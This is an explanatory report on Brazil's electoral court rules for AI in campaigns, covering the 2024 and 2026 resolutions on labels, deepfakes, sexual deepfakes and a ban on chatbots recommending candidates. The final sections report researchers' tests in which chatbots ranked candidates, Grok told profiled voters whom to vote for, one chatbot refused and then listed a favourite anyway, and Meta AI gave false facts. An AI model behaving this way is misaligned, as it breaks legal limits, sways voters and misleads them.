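# Brazil's electoral court and its 2026 measures against illegal AI in elections

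## Brazil's electoral court and its AI rules up to 2024

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, TSE) organises the country's elections, writes the detailed rules for them and judges disputes over them. In February 2024 it introduced its first rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in election campaigns. It expanded them in 2026, before a general election in which Brazilians chose a president, and placed new duties on social networks and AI companies.

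The TSE heads the Electoral Justice, a separate branch of the judiciary that also includes regional courts and local electoral judges. The Constitution requires it to have at least seven judges. The Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's constitutional court, elects three of its own justices by secret ballot. The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for ordinary federal law, elects two of its own judges in the same way. The President of the Republic appoints the other two from a list of six lawyers drawn up by the Supreme Federal Court. Judges serve two-year terms, with no more than two in a row, so a rule is often applied by different judges from those who adopted it.

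The court's president and vice-president always come from the three Supreme Federal Court members. When the 2026 campaign opened, Kassio Nunes Marques was president and André Mendonça vice-president. Jair Bolsonaro had appointed both to the Supreme Federal Court while he was president of Brazil. According to the TSE's *Inteligência artificial e eleições* (2026), the other five judges were Dias Toffoli, Antonio Carlos Ferreira, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha.

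The court where a case starts depends on the office at stake. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.735, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), which deals with electoral offences, the TSE investigates those in the presidential race, regional courts handle those involving governors, senators and deputies, and local judges handle municipal ones. The 2024 elections were only for mayors and councillors, so local judges across the country made the first decisions on AI. In a presidential year, many of the important cases start at the TSE.

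### Resolutions, ordinances and rulings

The power of Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, to write election rules comes from statute. In the preamble to *Resolução nº 23.732, de 27 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), the resolution that introduced the AI rules, the judges relied on article 23 of the Electoral Code, which lets the TSE issue the instructions it thinks fit for carrying out the Code, and on two articles of the Elections Law of 1997. Article 57-J requires the court to regulate online campaigning in line with current technology. Under article 105, the court must first hear the political parties in public and must finish by 5 March of the election year. It may not restrict rights or create penalties that the law does not already contain.

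Brazil had no federal law on AI in elections in 2024, and *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras* (Santano, 2025) presents the resolution as a response to that gap. *New Analysis Reveals Scope of 'Fake News' Referencing or Produced by AI* (Tardáguila, 2024) criticises how the court filled it. Alexandre de Moraes, then the TSE's president, had submitted a text to Congress, but the court went ahead without a vote there, which Tardáguila considered partly at odds with democratic norms. The objection is fair, given that an elected mayor can lose office under the resolution. However, Congress had delegated the regulation of online campaigning to the court, and the election was only seven months away.

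The TSE acts through three kinds of instrument, and much of what happened in 2026 turns on which one it used.

A resolution is a set of general rules that the judges adopt by collective vote. For each election, they usually amend an existing resolution rather than write a new one. The AI rules of 2024 and 2026 both amend Resolution 23.610 of 2019, which covers campaign advertising.

The court's president signs ordinances (*portarias*) alone, but only to put an existing resolution into practice. Nunes Marques described the sequence to foreign diplomats in August 2026, in a speech printed in the TSE's *Sessão Informativa para as Embaixadas* (2026). He had proposed a new article requiring digital platforms to file plans for complying with the election rules. After the bench added the article to the resolution, he met the platforms, took suggestions and issued an ordinance setting out what the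 plans had to contain.

Most disputes over campaign content begin with a complaint (*representação*), in which a party, a candidate or a prosecutor asks a judge to remove content or impose a penalty. One judge can quickly make an interim order, which the full bench may later confirm or overturn. A ruling decides only its own case, though campaign lawyers study it for signs of how later cases may be decided. The 2024 resolution made an exception for falsehoods about the voting machines, the electoral process or the electoral courts. If the full TSE has already ordered the removal of such a claim, or has let it stand, lower judges must follow that decision when the same content reappears, even if it has been re-edited. The exception does not cover falsehoods about candidates.

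### The 2026 calendar

The 2026 general election filled every elected post above the municipal level except a third of the Senate. Nunes Marques listed the posts for the diplomats: president and vice-president, 27 governors, 54 senators, 513 federal deputies and 1,059 state deputies. More than 150 million people could vote.

The Elections Law allows campaign advertising only after 15 August, so the official campaign opened on 16 August. The first round took place on 4 October. A candidate for president or governor needs more than half of the valid votes to win outright; otherwise, the top two go to a run-off. The run-off took place on Sunday 25 October (The Rio Times, *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts*, 2026). Since 2024, the labelling duty and the deepfake ban have also covered political and electoral content outside the official campaign period.

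### Generative AI and deepfakes

Generative AI programs learn patterns from large collections of text, pictures, sound or video, and then produce new material of the same kind. A user can type a sentence and get a convincing photograph of an event that never happened. A voice-cloning program can use a recording of a person to read any script aloud in that person's voice.

A deepfake is a realistic AI-generated recording in which a person appears to say or do something they never said or did. The word combines "deep learning", the technique behind these programs, with "fake". *Da regulação vigente no campo eleitoral*, a set of training slides from the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso (TRE-MT), lists three varieties: face-swaps, which put one person's face on another's body; lip-syncs, which redraw the mouth to fit new words; and "puppet-master" fakes, which make the target copy an actor's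 movements. The slides distinguish these from cheapfakes, which can be made with simple tools. Examples include a slowed-down clip or a genuine video with a misleading cut.

Becker Castellaro, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, found no reliable way to detect AI content quickly and accurately enough to prevent the worst harm. As a result, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and experts may be unable to prove otherwise.

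### Resolution 23.732 of February 2024

New ways of spreading falsehoods had caught Brazil's authorities unprepared in two earlier elections. The Brazilian Report's *Once a trailblazer in electoral AI rules, Brazil is now falling behind* (2026) describes the mass messaging on WhatsApp in 2018 and the flood of false videos and livestreams in 2022. Many people expected AI to be the next problem, because fabricated audio and images would make lies more believable. In *AI, climate and voting machines*, the fact-checking agency Lupa covered a similar warning about the October 2024 municipal elections from researchers at the Getulio Vargas Foundation (FGV), a Brazilian university and research institute.

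The full bench approved the resolution on 27 February 2024, and Cármen Lúcia was the judge in charge of the text. The next day Moraes warned that candidates who used AI to harm opponents would lose their registration or, if already elected, their mandate, as Grattan reported in *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*.

Article 9-B, the first of the two main AI articles, required anyone using AI to create or alter images or sound in campaign advertising to disclose, prominently and accessibly, that the material was fabricated or manipulated and which technology had produced it. The notice had to come at the start of audio pieces, as a watermark and in the audio description on still images, and on every page of printed matter. Video had to meet the requirements for both audio and still images. No label was needed for improvements to picture or sound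 quality, graphic elements such as logos, or customary campaign techniques such as a montage that puts a candidate and a supporter in one photograph. The Mato Grosso slides add that making a candidate look younger or more attractive does need a label, a point that is not in the resolution itself. Campaigns could also use labelled chatbots and avatars, provided these did not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

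Article 9-C bans certain content even if it is labelled. It forbids fabricated or manipulated material that spreads plainly false or out-of-context facts and could upset the fairness of the contest or the integrity of the process. It also bans deepfakes. Campaigns may not use synthetic audio or video to harm or favour a candidacy if it creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person "living, dead or fictitious", even with that person's permission.

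The ban is so wide that, read literally, it stops a candidate from using a clone of his own voice to read his own programme. It also means that article 9-B allows less than it appears to, since much of what a campaign might want to do with AI involves a human face or voice. According to the Mato Grosso slides, synthetic content is allowed if it does not misinform and does not show human beings. But the deepfake clause covers only audio and video, so a fake photograph could be banned only under the rule on false facts, if at all.

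The judges could not create a new penalty, so they classified a breach of article 9-C as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. Electoral law already allowed a court to cancel a candidate's registration or remove an elected politician on those grounds. The rule's wording makes removal sound automatic, but the Mato Grosso slides describe it as a possibility, depending on how serious the case is.

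The resolution also required platforms to adopt and publish measures against plainly false content that threatened the electoral process, run working complaint channels and, in each election year, assess the risks their services created. Platforms became jointly liable if they failed to remove certain material immediately during the election period, including AI content without the required label. According to the slides, critics objected that Brazil's 2014 internet law had tied liability to disobeying a court order, whereas the TSE now expected companies to judge for themselves what was unlawful, with many borderline cases and little time.

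### What happened in the 2024 municipal elections

FGV's communication school found that most of the AI content that gained traction was satirical and easy to identify, according to a summary in The Brazilian Report that gives no sample size. FGV researchers describe their methods in more detail in a paper by Becker Castellaro and colleagues, written with International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democratic elections. For the chapter on Brazil and Mexico, they used FGV reports on generative AI in elections around the world, news articles from the two countries, and continuous monitoring of public debate by FGV's social media laboratory. They concluded that campaigns had used AI less than people feared, often for purposes other than deception, and probably with little effect on results.

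The paper does not say how many items the researchers examined, so its account of 2024 is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. The same chapter also states that AI applications had "largely been used to undermine" the integrity of electoral information, which is hard to reconcile with its emphasis on humour and experiment. Its explanation for AI's small effect is more persuasive: the difficult part was always spreading falsehoods, which takes networks and an audience that already wants to believe them.

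The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, made an independent count of deepfakes in the local elections from 1 May to 27 October 2024. *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) lists 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes of local candidates, in 67 cities. Twenty-seven of the deepfakes accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct. Ten impersonated journalists or news programmes, five were pornographic images of women candidates, and only eight were satire. WhatsApp was the most common channel, with 25 cases.

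The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because they were gathered differently. DFRLab searched for posts and news reports containing the words "deepfake" or "artificial intelligence", and also searched 290 public WhatsApp groups and 815 official profiles of candidates and would-be candidates. People seldom report a joke the way they report a fake bribery recording, so this kind of search finds more of the harmful cases and misses most of the memes. FGV was describing what was visible in public debate as a whole. DFRLab's total also includes allegations nobody could verify, such as a disputed recording in the Fortaleza mayoral race. Even with these included, 78 cases are few for more than 5,500 municipalities. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) also describes the impact of deepfakes made by the public as relatively limited, but found that AI was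 widely used to write jingles and help low-budget campaigns produce material.

Tabata Amaral, a candidate for mayor of São Paulo, was one of the women targeted with pornographic fakes. She had also posted an altered video herself in April 2024, a clip from the film *Barbie* with the face of the sitting mayor, Ricardo Nunes, on the character Ken. Nunes's party complained to the electoral court, and Amaral replaced the clip with a crude collage. The court dismissed the complaint, finding no unlawful intent and treating the video as free speech. Judges elsewhere prohibited any deepfake, even one with a label, according to a Brazilian study of local rulings that Becker Castellaro and colleagues cite. In Gravataí, in the south, one judge ordered a council candidate to take down a picture of two opponents as clowns because it was a deepfake, but a second judge then decided that it was only a poorly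 made montage.

Fake content made with AI more than tripled in Brazil between 2024 and 2025, according to figures from Lupa's research arm reported in Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026).

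## The March 2026 resolution: what campaigns may do with AI

For the 2026 election, the TSE kept its 2024 rules on labels and deepfakes almost word for word and added a ban on new AI content showing candidates or public figures in the days around the vote. The full bench approved the changes on 2 March in *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), which amends Resolution 23.610. Most of the difficulties for campaigns come from reading the old and new paragraphs together, because the judges added further bans alongside the definition of a deepfake without changing the definition.

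### From the January draft to the March vote

Cármen Lúcia, then the TSE's president, put her vice-president, Kassio Nunes Marques, in charge of the revision in December 2025. The TSE's *Audiência Pública* (2025), a notice of 22 December, set public hearings for 3 to 5 February. On 7 January the Procuradoria-Geral Eleitoral, which heads Brazil's electoral prosecutors, wrote to its regional members about suggestions for the new rules in its *Ofício Circular nº 1/2026* (2026).

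The court published its draft in January. *Regras mais duras para uso de IA* (Bernardes and Esposito, 2026) listed compulsory labels, limits on campaign chatbots and a total ban on deepfakes among the proposals, but all three had been in force since 2024. A 232-page table from the TSE, which sets each public suggestion beside the existing text and Nunes Marques's decision on it, records no proposed change to articles 9-B and 9-C, the two main AI articles. The court therefore added the restricted period after the public had seen the draft.

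The advertising rules drew 326 suggestions, the second-highest number for any of the resolutions under review. The most restrictive suggestion on AI would have let campaigns use it only to improve pictures or sound, and would have required a label even for that. Its author argued that many of Brazil's 156 million voters would not understand a notice about "synthetic content", and that a correction hardly ever reaches the people who saw a viral deepfake. The author also wanted judges, overseen by electoral prosecutors, to decide what to remove instead of the platforms. Nunes Marques rejected the proposal. In his opinion, he thanked the prosecutors for their contributions to the resolution, but the table lists no author for this proposal, so it is not certain that it came from them.

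He also rejected suggestions that would have loosened the rules. One would have required a label only where AI content could mislead voters about what happened or who was speaking. The argument was that campaigns now use AI for routine editing that deceives nobody. Another would have limited the deepfake ban to believable imitations with a "concrete potential" to deceive. The table gives no reasons for either refusal, though the second suggestion dealt with the question that later divided judges and lawyers.

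The hearings did change other parts of the text. The January draft would have let private individuals pay to boost criticism of the government before the official campaign. Speakers attacked this proposal heavily and the court dropped it, according to *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a technical note by Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) from the Brazilian research and advocacy groups Artigo 19, IRIS and Aláfia Lab.

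The court approved the amendments without dissent on 2 March, three days before the legal deadline. In his opinion, Nunes Marques denied that they were meant to threaten and punish candidates. He wanted firm limits on online campaigning and more freedom for campaigning in the "real world", such as handing out leaflets in squares and parks, which he considered immune to algorithms.

### What needs a label

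Article 9-B requires campaigns to label content when they use AI "or equivalent technology" to create, replace, omit, merge or superimpose images or sounds, or to change their speed. The 2024 rules on what the label must disclose and where it must appear in each format still apply.

The 2026 resolution added the phrase "or equivalent technology" but does not define it. The phrase stops a campaign from arguing that its software is not really AI. A clip slowed down in an ordinary editing program to make an opponent sound drunk was hard to bring under the 2024 wording, but may now need a label.

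Campaigns can also write their own labels, as long as they are explicit, prominent and accessible. A foundation of forensic experts had proposed a fixed notice, "GERADO POR IA" ("generated by AI"), with a statement of whether the voice or the image had been altered and a lasting mark inside the file. It also wanted the TSE to be able to set a minimum size, contrast and duration. Nunes Marques rejected the proposal. The judge who hears a complaint decides whether a label, such as a pale watermark in the corner of a phone screen, is prominent enough.

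The exemptions for quality adjustments, graphic elements and customary campaign techniques are also unchanged from 2024. There is no exemption for humour. The court rejected a suggestion to state expressly that parody needs a label too, but the general wording of article 9-B already covers comic videos in campaign advertising.

Companies that sell boosting must now give advertisers a field to declare any use of AI. The advertisement must still carry its label even if the advertiser fills in this field.

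### What is banned even with consent

Article 9-C contains two bans with different tests, and lawyers need to keep them apart.

The general ban on manipulated content that spreads false or out-of-context facts covers any format, including text and photographs, whether or not AI was used. A judge must find both that the content is false or distorted and that it risks harming the election.

The deepfake ban covers synthetic audio or video of a person that a campaign uses to help or hurt a candidacy, with or without that person's permission. Permission would matter if the ban aimed only to protect the person imitated, but a clone can mislead voters even if that person approved it. The ban also covers fictitious people, which is more than is needed to keep voters from being misled. Read literally, it could apply to a jingle sung by a synthetic voice, one of the most common uses of AI by small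 campaigns in 2024.

Boselli and colleagues describe two readings that were competing when the resolution came out. The literal reading counts any such alteration as a deepfake, even if nobody could take it for real. The other counts only hyper-realistic content that looks authentic. The TSE could have chosen between them in March but left its 2024 definition unchanged.

The TSE leaned towards the literal reading in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), a ruling on altered images and voices in the 2024 mayoral race in Fortaleza. The judges treated the ban as "objective", meaning that the manipulation was itself the offence, whether or not it could fool a voter. The TSE returned to the definition in September 2026, in the dispute over an AI-generated Jair Bolsonaro.

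### Sexual deepfakes

The new ban on sexual deepfakes applies to AI companies, not directly to campaigns. A paragraph added to article 28, beside the rule against chatbots recommending candidates, bars providers of AI systems from creating or altering a photograph, video or other audiovisual record to show a scene of sex, nudity or pornography involving a candidate, even at a user's request. Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, described this as a ban on social media posts with montages of female candidates, or with nudity or pornography. However, the text also protects male candidates, and it covers making the images rather than posting them.

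A campaign that posts such a fake breaks other rules. The deepfake ban covers audio and video, but a complaint about a still picture would have to rely on the general rule about false facts or on Brazil's 2021 law against political violence towards women. This gap is awkward because a single fake photograph can be enough to cause harm.

Boselli and colleagues welcomed the decision to stop these images at the source, because removing them later does not undo the humiliation or the harm to a reputation. They point to the scandal in early 2026 over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which had produced about ten thousand images of undressed women and children. But the paragraph refers to a "candidate", while elsewhere in the resolution the judges wrote "pre-candidates" when they meant people who intended to run. The paragraph might therefore not protect a woman attacked with such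 an image in May, before her party had registered her.

### The restricted period

The main addition to article 9-B bans publishing, republishing or paying to boost "new" synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure. During the restricted period, the ban covers both free and paid posts, even if they are correctly labelled. Nunes Marques said the aim was to keep out "unwelcome surprises" at the most critical point of the election.

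Boselli and colleagues presume that the judges had a case from Buenos Aires in mind. Hours before the city's legislative election in 2025, an AI-generated video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and asking people to vote for her rival Manuel Adorni. There is no time to correct a video released so late. Luciana Santos, Brazil's science minister, made the same point in January in remarks quoted by Bernardes and Esposito, saying that people can establish that a clip is false, but the denial comes too late in a fast-moving campaign.

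The period covers the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after "the end of the vote" (*término do pleito*), but the resolution gives no clock times. Polling stations closed at 5 p.m. Brasília time on Sunday 4 October. On the most natural reading, both figures are counted from that moment, so the period ran from 5 p.m. on Thursday 1 October to 5 p.m. on Monday 5 October.

Nunes Marques's opinion describes the ban slightly differently, as covering the 72 hours before and the 24 hours after the vote. If the 72 hours count back from the opening of the polls at 8 a.m., the ban began at 8 a.m. on the Thursday, nine hours earlier. A careful campaign would have posted its last AI material on the Wednesday. By the same calculation, the ban for the run-off on 25 October runs from Thursday 22 October to 5 p.m. on Monday 26 October.

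Suppose a candidate for governor films herself promising a hospital, and her team uses AI to generate the building behind her. Her face and voice are real, and the video is properly labelled. She posts it on 29 September, five days before the vote. Article 9-B allows this, and so does article 9-C as long as the video does not present the hospital as one that already exists. Mato Grosso's regional court gave stricter advice in its training slides, accepting synthetic content only where no people appeared.

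On Friday 2 October, two days before the vote, she posts the same video again. This falls within the restricted period on either count, and her label no longer helps. Her best argument is that the video dates from Tuesday and so is not "new" content, but the article also bans republication. If "new" meant only material first published inside the period, that ban would cover little more than copies of posts that were already unlawful. A judge would probably order the second post down. The first could stay, since the article does not require campaigns to delete earlier material.

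She could not safely pay to promote the video either. Besides the new rule, a 2024 rule bans all paid boosting of online election advertising from 48 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it.

The result changes if the team cloned her voice or generated her face. Article 9-C, read literally, already made the video unlawful on the Tuesday, so the restricted period adds nothing. Boselli and colleagues' main objection to the new paragraph is that it may prohibit something that was prohibited all year. They think the judges probably wanted to bar all synthetic content for a few days as a precaution, even lawful, labelled content, but drafted the rule ambiguously.

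The restricted-period rule largely overlaps with the deepfake ban, but it also covers AI photographs, which the ban does not, and genuine footage in an AI-made setting. Even for deepfakes, the rule is easier to apply when a judge has only a few hours to act. The judge has to decide whether a clip is new, was made or altered with AI, and features a candidate or public figure, but does not have to decide whether it is false or realistic.

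Two details of the drafting could still cause trouble. The article applies to content that "uses" a candidate's image or voice, whereas Nunes Marques's opinion refers to content that "modifies" them. Under the opinion's narrower wording, the hospital video might have been acceptable on the Friday after all. The exemption for quality adjustments also lifts only the duty to label and does not mention the restricted period. A campaign that used AI to remove noise from a genuine speech and posted it on the Saturday would have to argue that the cleaned-up recording is not "synthetic content", which ought to succeed but is not certain from the text.

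The table applies the rules to five pieces of campaign material, taking the deepfake ban literally.

| Material | Before the restricted period | New post during it |
|---|---|---|
| AI animation of a city, with no people | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label |
| Genuine footage of a candidate before an AI-made building | Allowed with a label | Banned |
| AI photograph of a candidate at an event that never happened | Needs a label; banned if it spreads harmful falsehoods | Banned |
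| Clone of a candidate's voice reading the candidate's own programme | Banned | Banned |
| Genuine speech after AI noise removal | Allowed without a label | Unclear |

### Removal, fines and loss of office

Article 9-B requires the immediate removal of any advertisement that lacks its label or violates the restricted period, on the platform's own initiative or by court order. Removal is the easiest sanction to obtain because the complainant does not have to show that anyone believed the advertisement or that the campaign meant to deceive.

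Under article 9-H of the TSE's 2024 text, which is still in force, a judge can also impose a fine even if the content is taken down. The fine, set by article 57-D of the Elections Law, ranges from R$5,000 to R$30,000. It applies to the person who published the material, and to the candidate who benefited only if there is proof that the candidate knew of it beforehand.

Article 9-H lists breaches of the two bans in article 9-C and of the general duty to check information before using it, but not breaches of article 9-B. A judge would need another legal basis to fine a campaign only for forgetting a label. The resolution does not support the account in Correio Braziliense (2026), which, in answers to readers' legal questions, placed the fine in article 9-B and applied it to missing labels. The newspaper adds that a campaign that falsely attributes its advertisement to someone else faces a further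 fine under article 57-H of the same law.

A candidate can still lose their registration or office over a breach of either ban in article 9-C, which counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media. Article 9-B also allows an investigation on those grounds after content is removed for breaching the restricted period or the labelling duty.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.757* (2026), a companion measure the court adopted the same day, covers more conduct but is less categorical about the consequences. Any use of AI content that breaches the electoral rules counts as misuse of the media, but whether it is also an abuse of political or economic power depends on the circumstances of the case. In principle, even an unlabelled video could lead to proceedings against a candidate.

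In practice the threshold is much higher. Brazil's Ineligibility Law of 1990 requires judges in abuse cases to assess how grave the circumstances were, but not to find that the conduct could have changed the result. One late post with an AI background would hardly qualify, while a well-financed operation that spread an opponent's cloned voice across a state might. Judges have wide discretion over cases in between, and a candidate cannot tell from the resolution alone which conduct would qualify.

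### Weak fines and private messages

The maximum fine under article 57-D is R$30,000, whether the offender is running for state deputy or for president. A presidential campaign could treat it as an advertising cost. The court's answer is that it may not create penalties, so only Congress can raise the amount. The threat of losing office is meant to deter campaigns that the fine does not, but it is a slow and uncertain remedy for a video that circulates for two days.

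The existing fine comes from an article that was originally about anonymous online content. According to one of the rejected suggestions in the TSE's table, the court's case law extends the fine to falsehoods by people who sign their names, but lawyers still argue about this. The suggestion would have put the fine of R$5,000 to R$30,000 into the AI rules themselves, clarifying its legal basis without increasing it.

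Private messaging is a bigger gap. Article 33 exempts messages that an individual sends consensually, in private or in groups with restricted membership, from the rules on campaign advertising. So someone who forwards a deepfake to the family WhatsApp group does not break the resolution. WhatsApp was the most common channel for the deepfakes that DFRLab found in 2024. The resolution sets no limit on the size of a "restricted" group, and the court rejected a suggestion to extend the ban on false campaign content to private messaging apps.

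The exemption makes sense because enforcing advertising rules in private conversations would mean monitoring them. Campaigns are not fully exempt, however, because the companion resolution expressly includes messaging services when it treats spreading false information against an opponent as misuse of the media. A campaign is therefore at risk if it distributes fakes through WhatsApp, but an ordinary voter who forwards them is not. Supporters' groups are harder to judge, because volunteers there forward material that may or may not have come from the campaign.

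### Vague terms and lawful speech

Several words that determine whether content is lawful are undefined. "Public figure" could mean a senator, a footballer or a popular influencer. Prosecutors have preferred the broad readings. For example, the Procuradoria Regional Eleitoral no Rio Grande do Norte (2026), the state's electoral prosecutors' office, described the resolution in a recommendation as introducing an "absolute" ban on creating or replacing people's images and voices, although the ban dated from 2024.

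The argument for broad wording is that it allows faster decisions. Cármen Lúcia, quoted by Bernardes and Esposito, warned that technology used to spread lies could lead to the "contamination" of elections, and judging how convincing each fake is would take too long during a campaign. But broad wording also covers harmless material, so an obvious caricature can break the same rule as a forged confession.

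Article 27 of the resolution gives ordinary voters some protection. Judges may limit what an identifiable person writes online only if it offends the honour or image of candidates or parties, or spreads claims the person knows to be untrue. But Nunes Marques rejected a proposal to open the resolution with a guarantee of political criticism and opinion, along with a requirement to show concrete harm before acting. He wrote in his opinion that the court did not mean to inhibit the electoral contest, but the rules do not include that assurance.

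Boselli and colleagues see a particular danger in the new article 9-I. In a complaint about AI content, the judge may reverse the burden of proof if manipulation would be excessively hard for the complainant to prove for technical reasons. The person accused then has to show how and at which stages AI was used, and that the information is true. Boselli and colleagues accept that the intention was good, because a convincing fake is very hard for its victim to expose.

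They worry that a campaign could use the article against genuine recordings by alleging that an embarrassing video is synthetic and leaving the other side to prove otherwise. Simple editing on a phone leaves no technical record for an expert to audit, and someone who only reposted a clip may not have access to the original. Detection software has high error rates, so it may not clear an innocent defendant, who at worst would have to prove that something did not happen.

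Under the article, judges may reverse the burden of proof only where the ordinary burden would be excessive, and they must give reasons. Article 9-J also lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities and other bodies that employ experts in digital forensics. These safeguards depend on judges applying them carefully while deciding urgent complaints.

One suggestion that Nunes Marques rejected would have required candidates to keep the source files of their AI advertisements, and a record of the tools used, for 180 days after the vote. Campaigns had no duty to do this in 2026, but article 9-I gave them a strong reason to.

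## The ban on chatbots giving voting advice

The March 2026 resolution also added paragraph 1-C to article 28 of the campaign advertising rules, barring AI companies' chatbots from ranking, recommending or favouring candidates. The 2024 rules covered chatbots run by campaigns, but not those like ChatGPT that voters might ask for help.

### What the paragraph forbids

The duty applies to companies that offer AI systems "or equivalent technology", not to their users. All four items in the paragraph apply even if a user asks for the forbidden answer.

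Item I bans ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates, campaigns, parties or party alliances. Item II bans giving opinions, stating an electoral preference, recommending a vote, and any other direct or indirect favouring or disfavouring, so advice not to vote for someone is also unlawful. Item III bans sexual images of candidates. Item IV bans AI services from producing election advertising that amounts to political violence against women, such as a leaflet that calls an opponent unfit for office because she is a woman.

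None of the four prohibitions covers information on how, when or where to vote, so a chatbot may still explain which documents to bring or when the polls close. It may also name the candidates and describe their records and proposals, as long as it does not favour anyone. The paragraph sets no fine of its own, although AI services later had to document their safeguards in compliance plans.

The one reason Nunes Marques gave for the ban in his opinion was to prevent "algorithmic interference" in how voters decide. He did not explain why an answer a voter asked for counts as interference, or how to distinguish giving information from showing favour.

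### Three questions a voter might ask

"Where is my polling place?" is an easy case under the ban because a chatbot can answer it without mentioning any candidate, but the answer may be wrong. *Boca de IA* (2026), the first in a series of tests by the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), reports that in March the AI search service Perplexity denied that Brazil would hold a presidential election in 2026. Such a mistake could keep someone from voting, but paragraph 1-C does not cover it because it favours nobody.

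The ban is harder to apply when a voter asks a chatbot to summarise the programmes of two named candidates, such as President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair Bolsonaro's son. The chatbot isn't recommending either candidate, because the voter chose them, but its summary could still favour one through the order, the space given to each and the criticisms included. When ITS Rio asked in March who was best on crime, Anthropic's chatbot Claude quoted a tough promise by Ronaldo Caiado, the governor of Goiás. On Lula's security proposal, it added that Congress would probably resist the plan and that the plan might not win him votes. Even if each statement was accurate, the answer as a whole could put Lula at a disadvantage.

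If the voter asks about "the main candidates" instead, the chatbot also has to decide whom to leave out. In May, ITS Rio found that few chatbots mentioned candidates with low poll ratings, such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta.

The ban could apply even to the order in which chatbots name candidates. Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported on an FGV survey in which chatbots did not recommend a candidate, but they named Lula before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz did not treat this as a sign of political preference. Lula was the sitting president and led many polls, so a list ordered by incumbency or by those polls would start with him. But if "prioritise" includes the order of names, almost all of those answers broke the rule.

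A chatbot must decline to answer "Who should I vote for?" Many declined but then continued answering. In July, Claude refused to tell a tester whom to choose, but offered a "neutral overview" and listed Lula first. ITS Rio's researchers counted this as ranking the candidates. A judge might consider it just a list of candidates, which a voter could find in any newspaper.

### How chatbots answered in 2026

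ITS Rio ran the most detailed series of tests. Its researchers opened a new free account on each of seven services and started a new conversation for every question, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They asked who the presidential candidates were, whom to vote for, and who was best overall or on crime, health and the economy. They also asked who the best candidate for governor was in five states. They ran one round in March, before the resolution was published, and another in May, about two months after its publication.

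Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reported on the fourth round, which ran from 2 to 6 July and extended the questions about governors to all 27 states. The table gives the share of answers that ITS Rio classified as ranking or prioritising candidates.

| Chatbot | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
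| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

On average, chatbots ranked candidates more often after the ban, but the increase between March and May came entirely from Meta AI. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Meta replaced the model behind its chatbot in early April, which ITS Rio considers a possible cause. The May figures are based on only about eleven answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's score by about nine percentage points.

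The July figures are harder to compare with the earlier ones because most of the questions were now about governors. Chatbots ranked candidates in 93% of answers about governors, compared with 81% of answers about the presidency. ITS Rio also defined ranking broadly, to include presenting one name as the favourite, giving one candidate more prominence than the others, or mentioning only a few candidates without explaining the choice.

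ITS Rio acknowledged in its first report that the four verbs in item I were unclear and that no settled case law interpreted them. It therefore adopted its own strict reading, under which any ranking is unlawful, even one that follows the polls. *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) presented the July result as a 90% rate of violations, which is true only if the courts accept ITS Rio's reading. The tests also took place before parties had registered their candidates, and item I refers to "candidates", not pre-candidates. Item II's ban on favouring is broad enough that a judge might still apply it to pre-candidates.

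Some chatbot answers would be hard to defend under any interpretation of the ban. In May, Grok ended an answer about crime with a "practical recommendation" that rated Caiado's record the best. Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas the strongest name for governor of São Paulo, based partly on betting odds from Polymarket, a foreign prediction market. In April, Brazil's National Monetary Council had banned prediction-market contracts on elections.

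Ekō, an international corporate accountability campaign group, tested how chatbots respond when they know something about the voter. Between 24 June and 1 July, its researchers created three profiles with different political leanings and put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Meta AI. *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper Diário da Região, described the results. Grok advised the conservative profile to choose Flávio Bolsonaro, saying that voting for Lula made no sense for such a person, and advised the progressive profile to choose Lula. Meta AI wrongly stated that Jair Bolsonaro had been neither convicted nor imprisoned over the attempted coup.

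According to the editorial, the false statements were a bigger problem than the recommendations. Paragraph 1-C puts more emphasis on the recommendations. It clearly prohibits Grok's advice, but covers Meta AI's mistake only if a judge decides that it favoured someone.

Studies closer to the vote also disagreed. *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported that AI tools suggested candidates, citing an analysis of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations. The FGV survey found no recommendations. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots still picked a candidate after refusing. The chatbots got most election facts right but cast doubt on the voting machines. The TSE saw little reason to worry.

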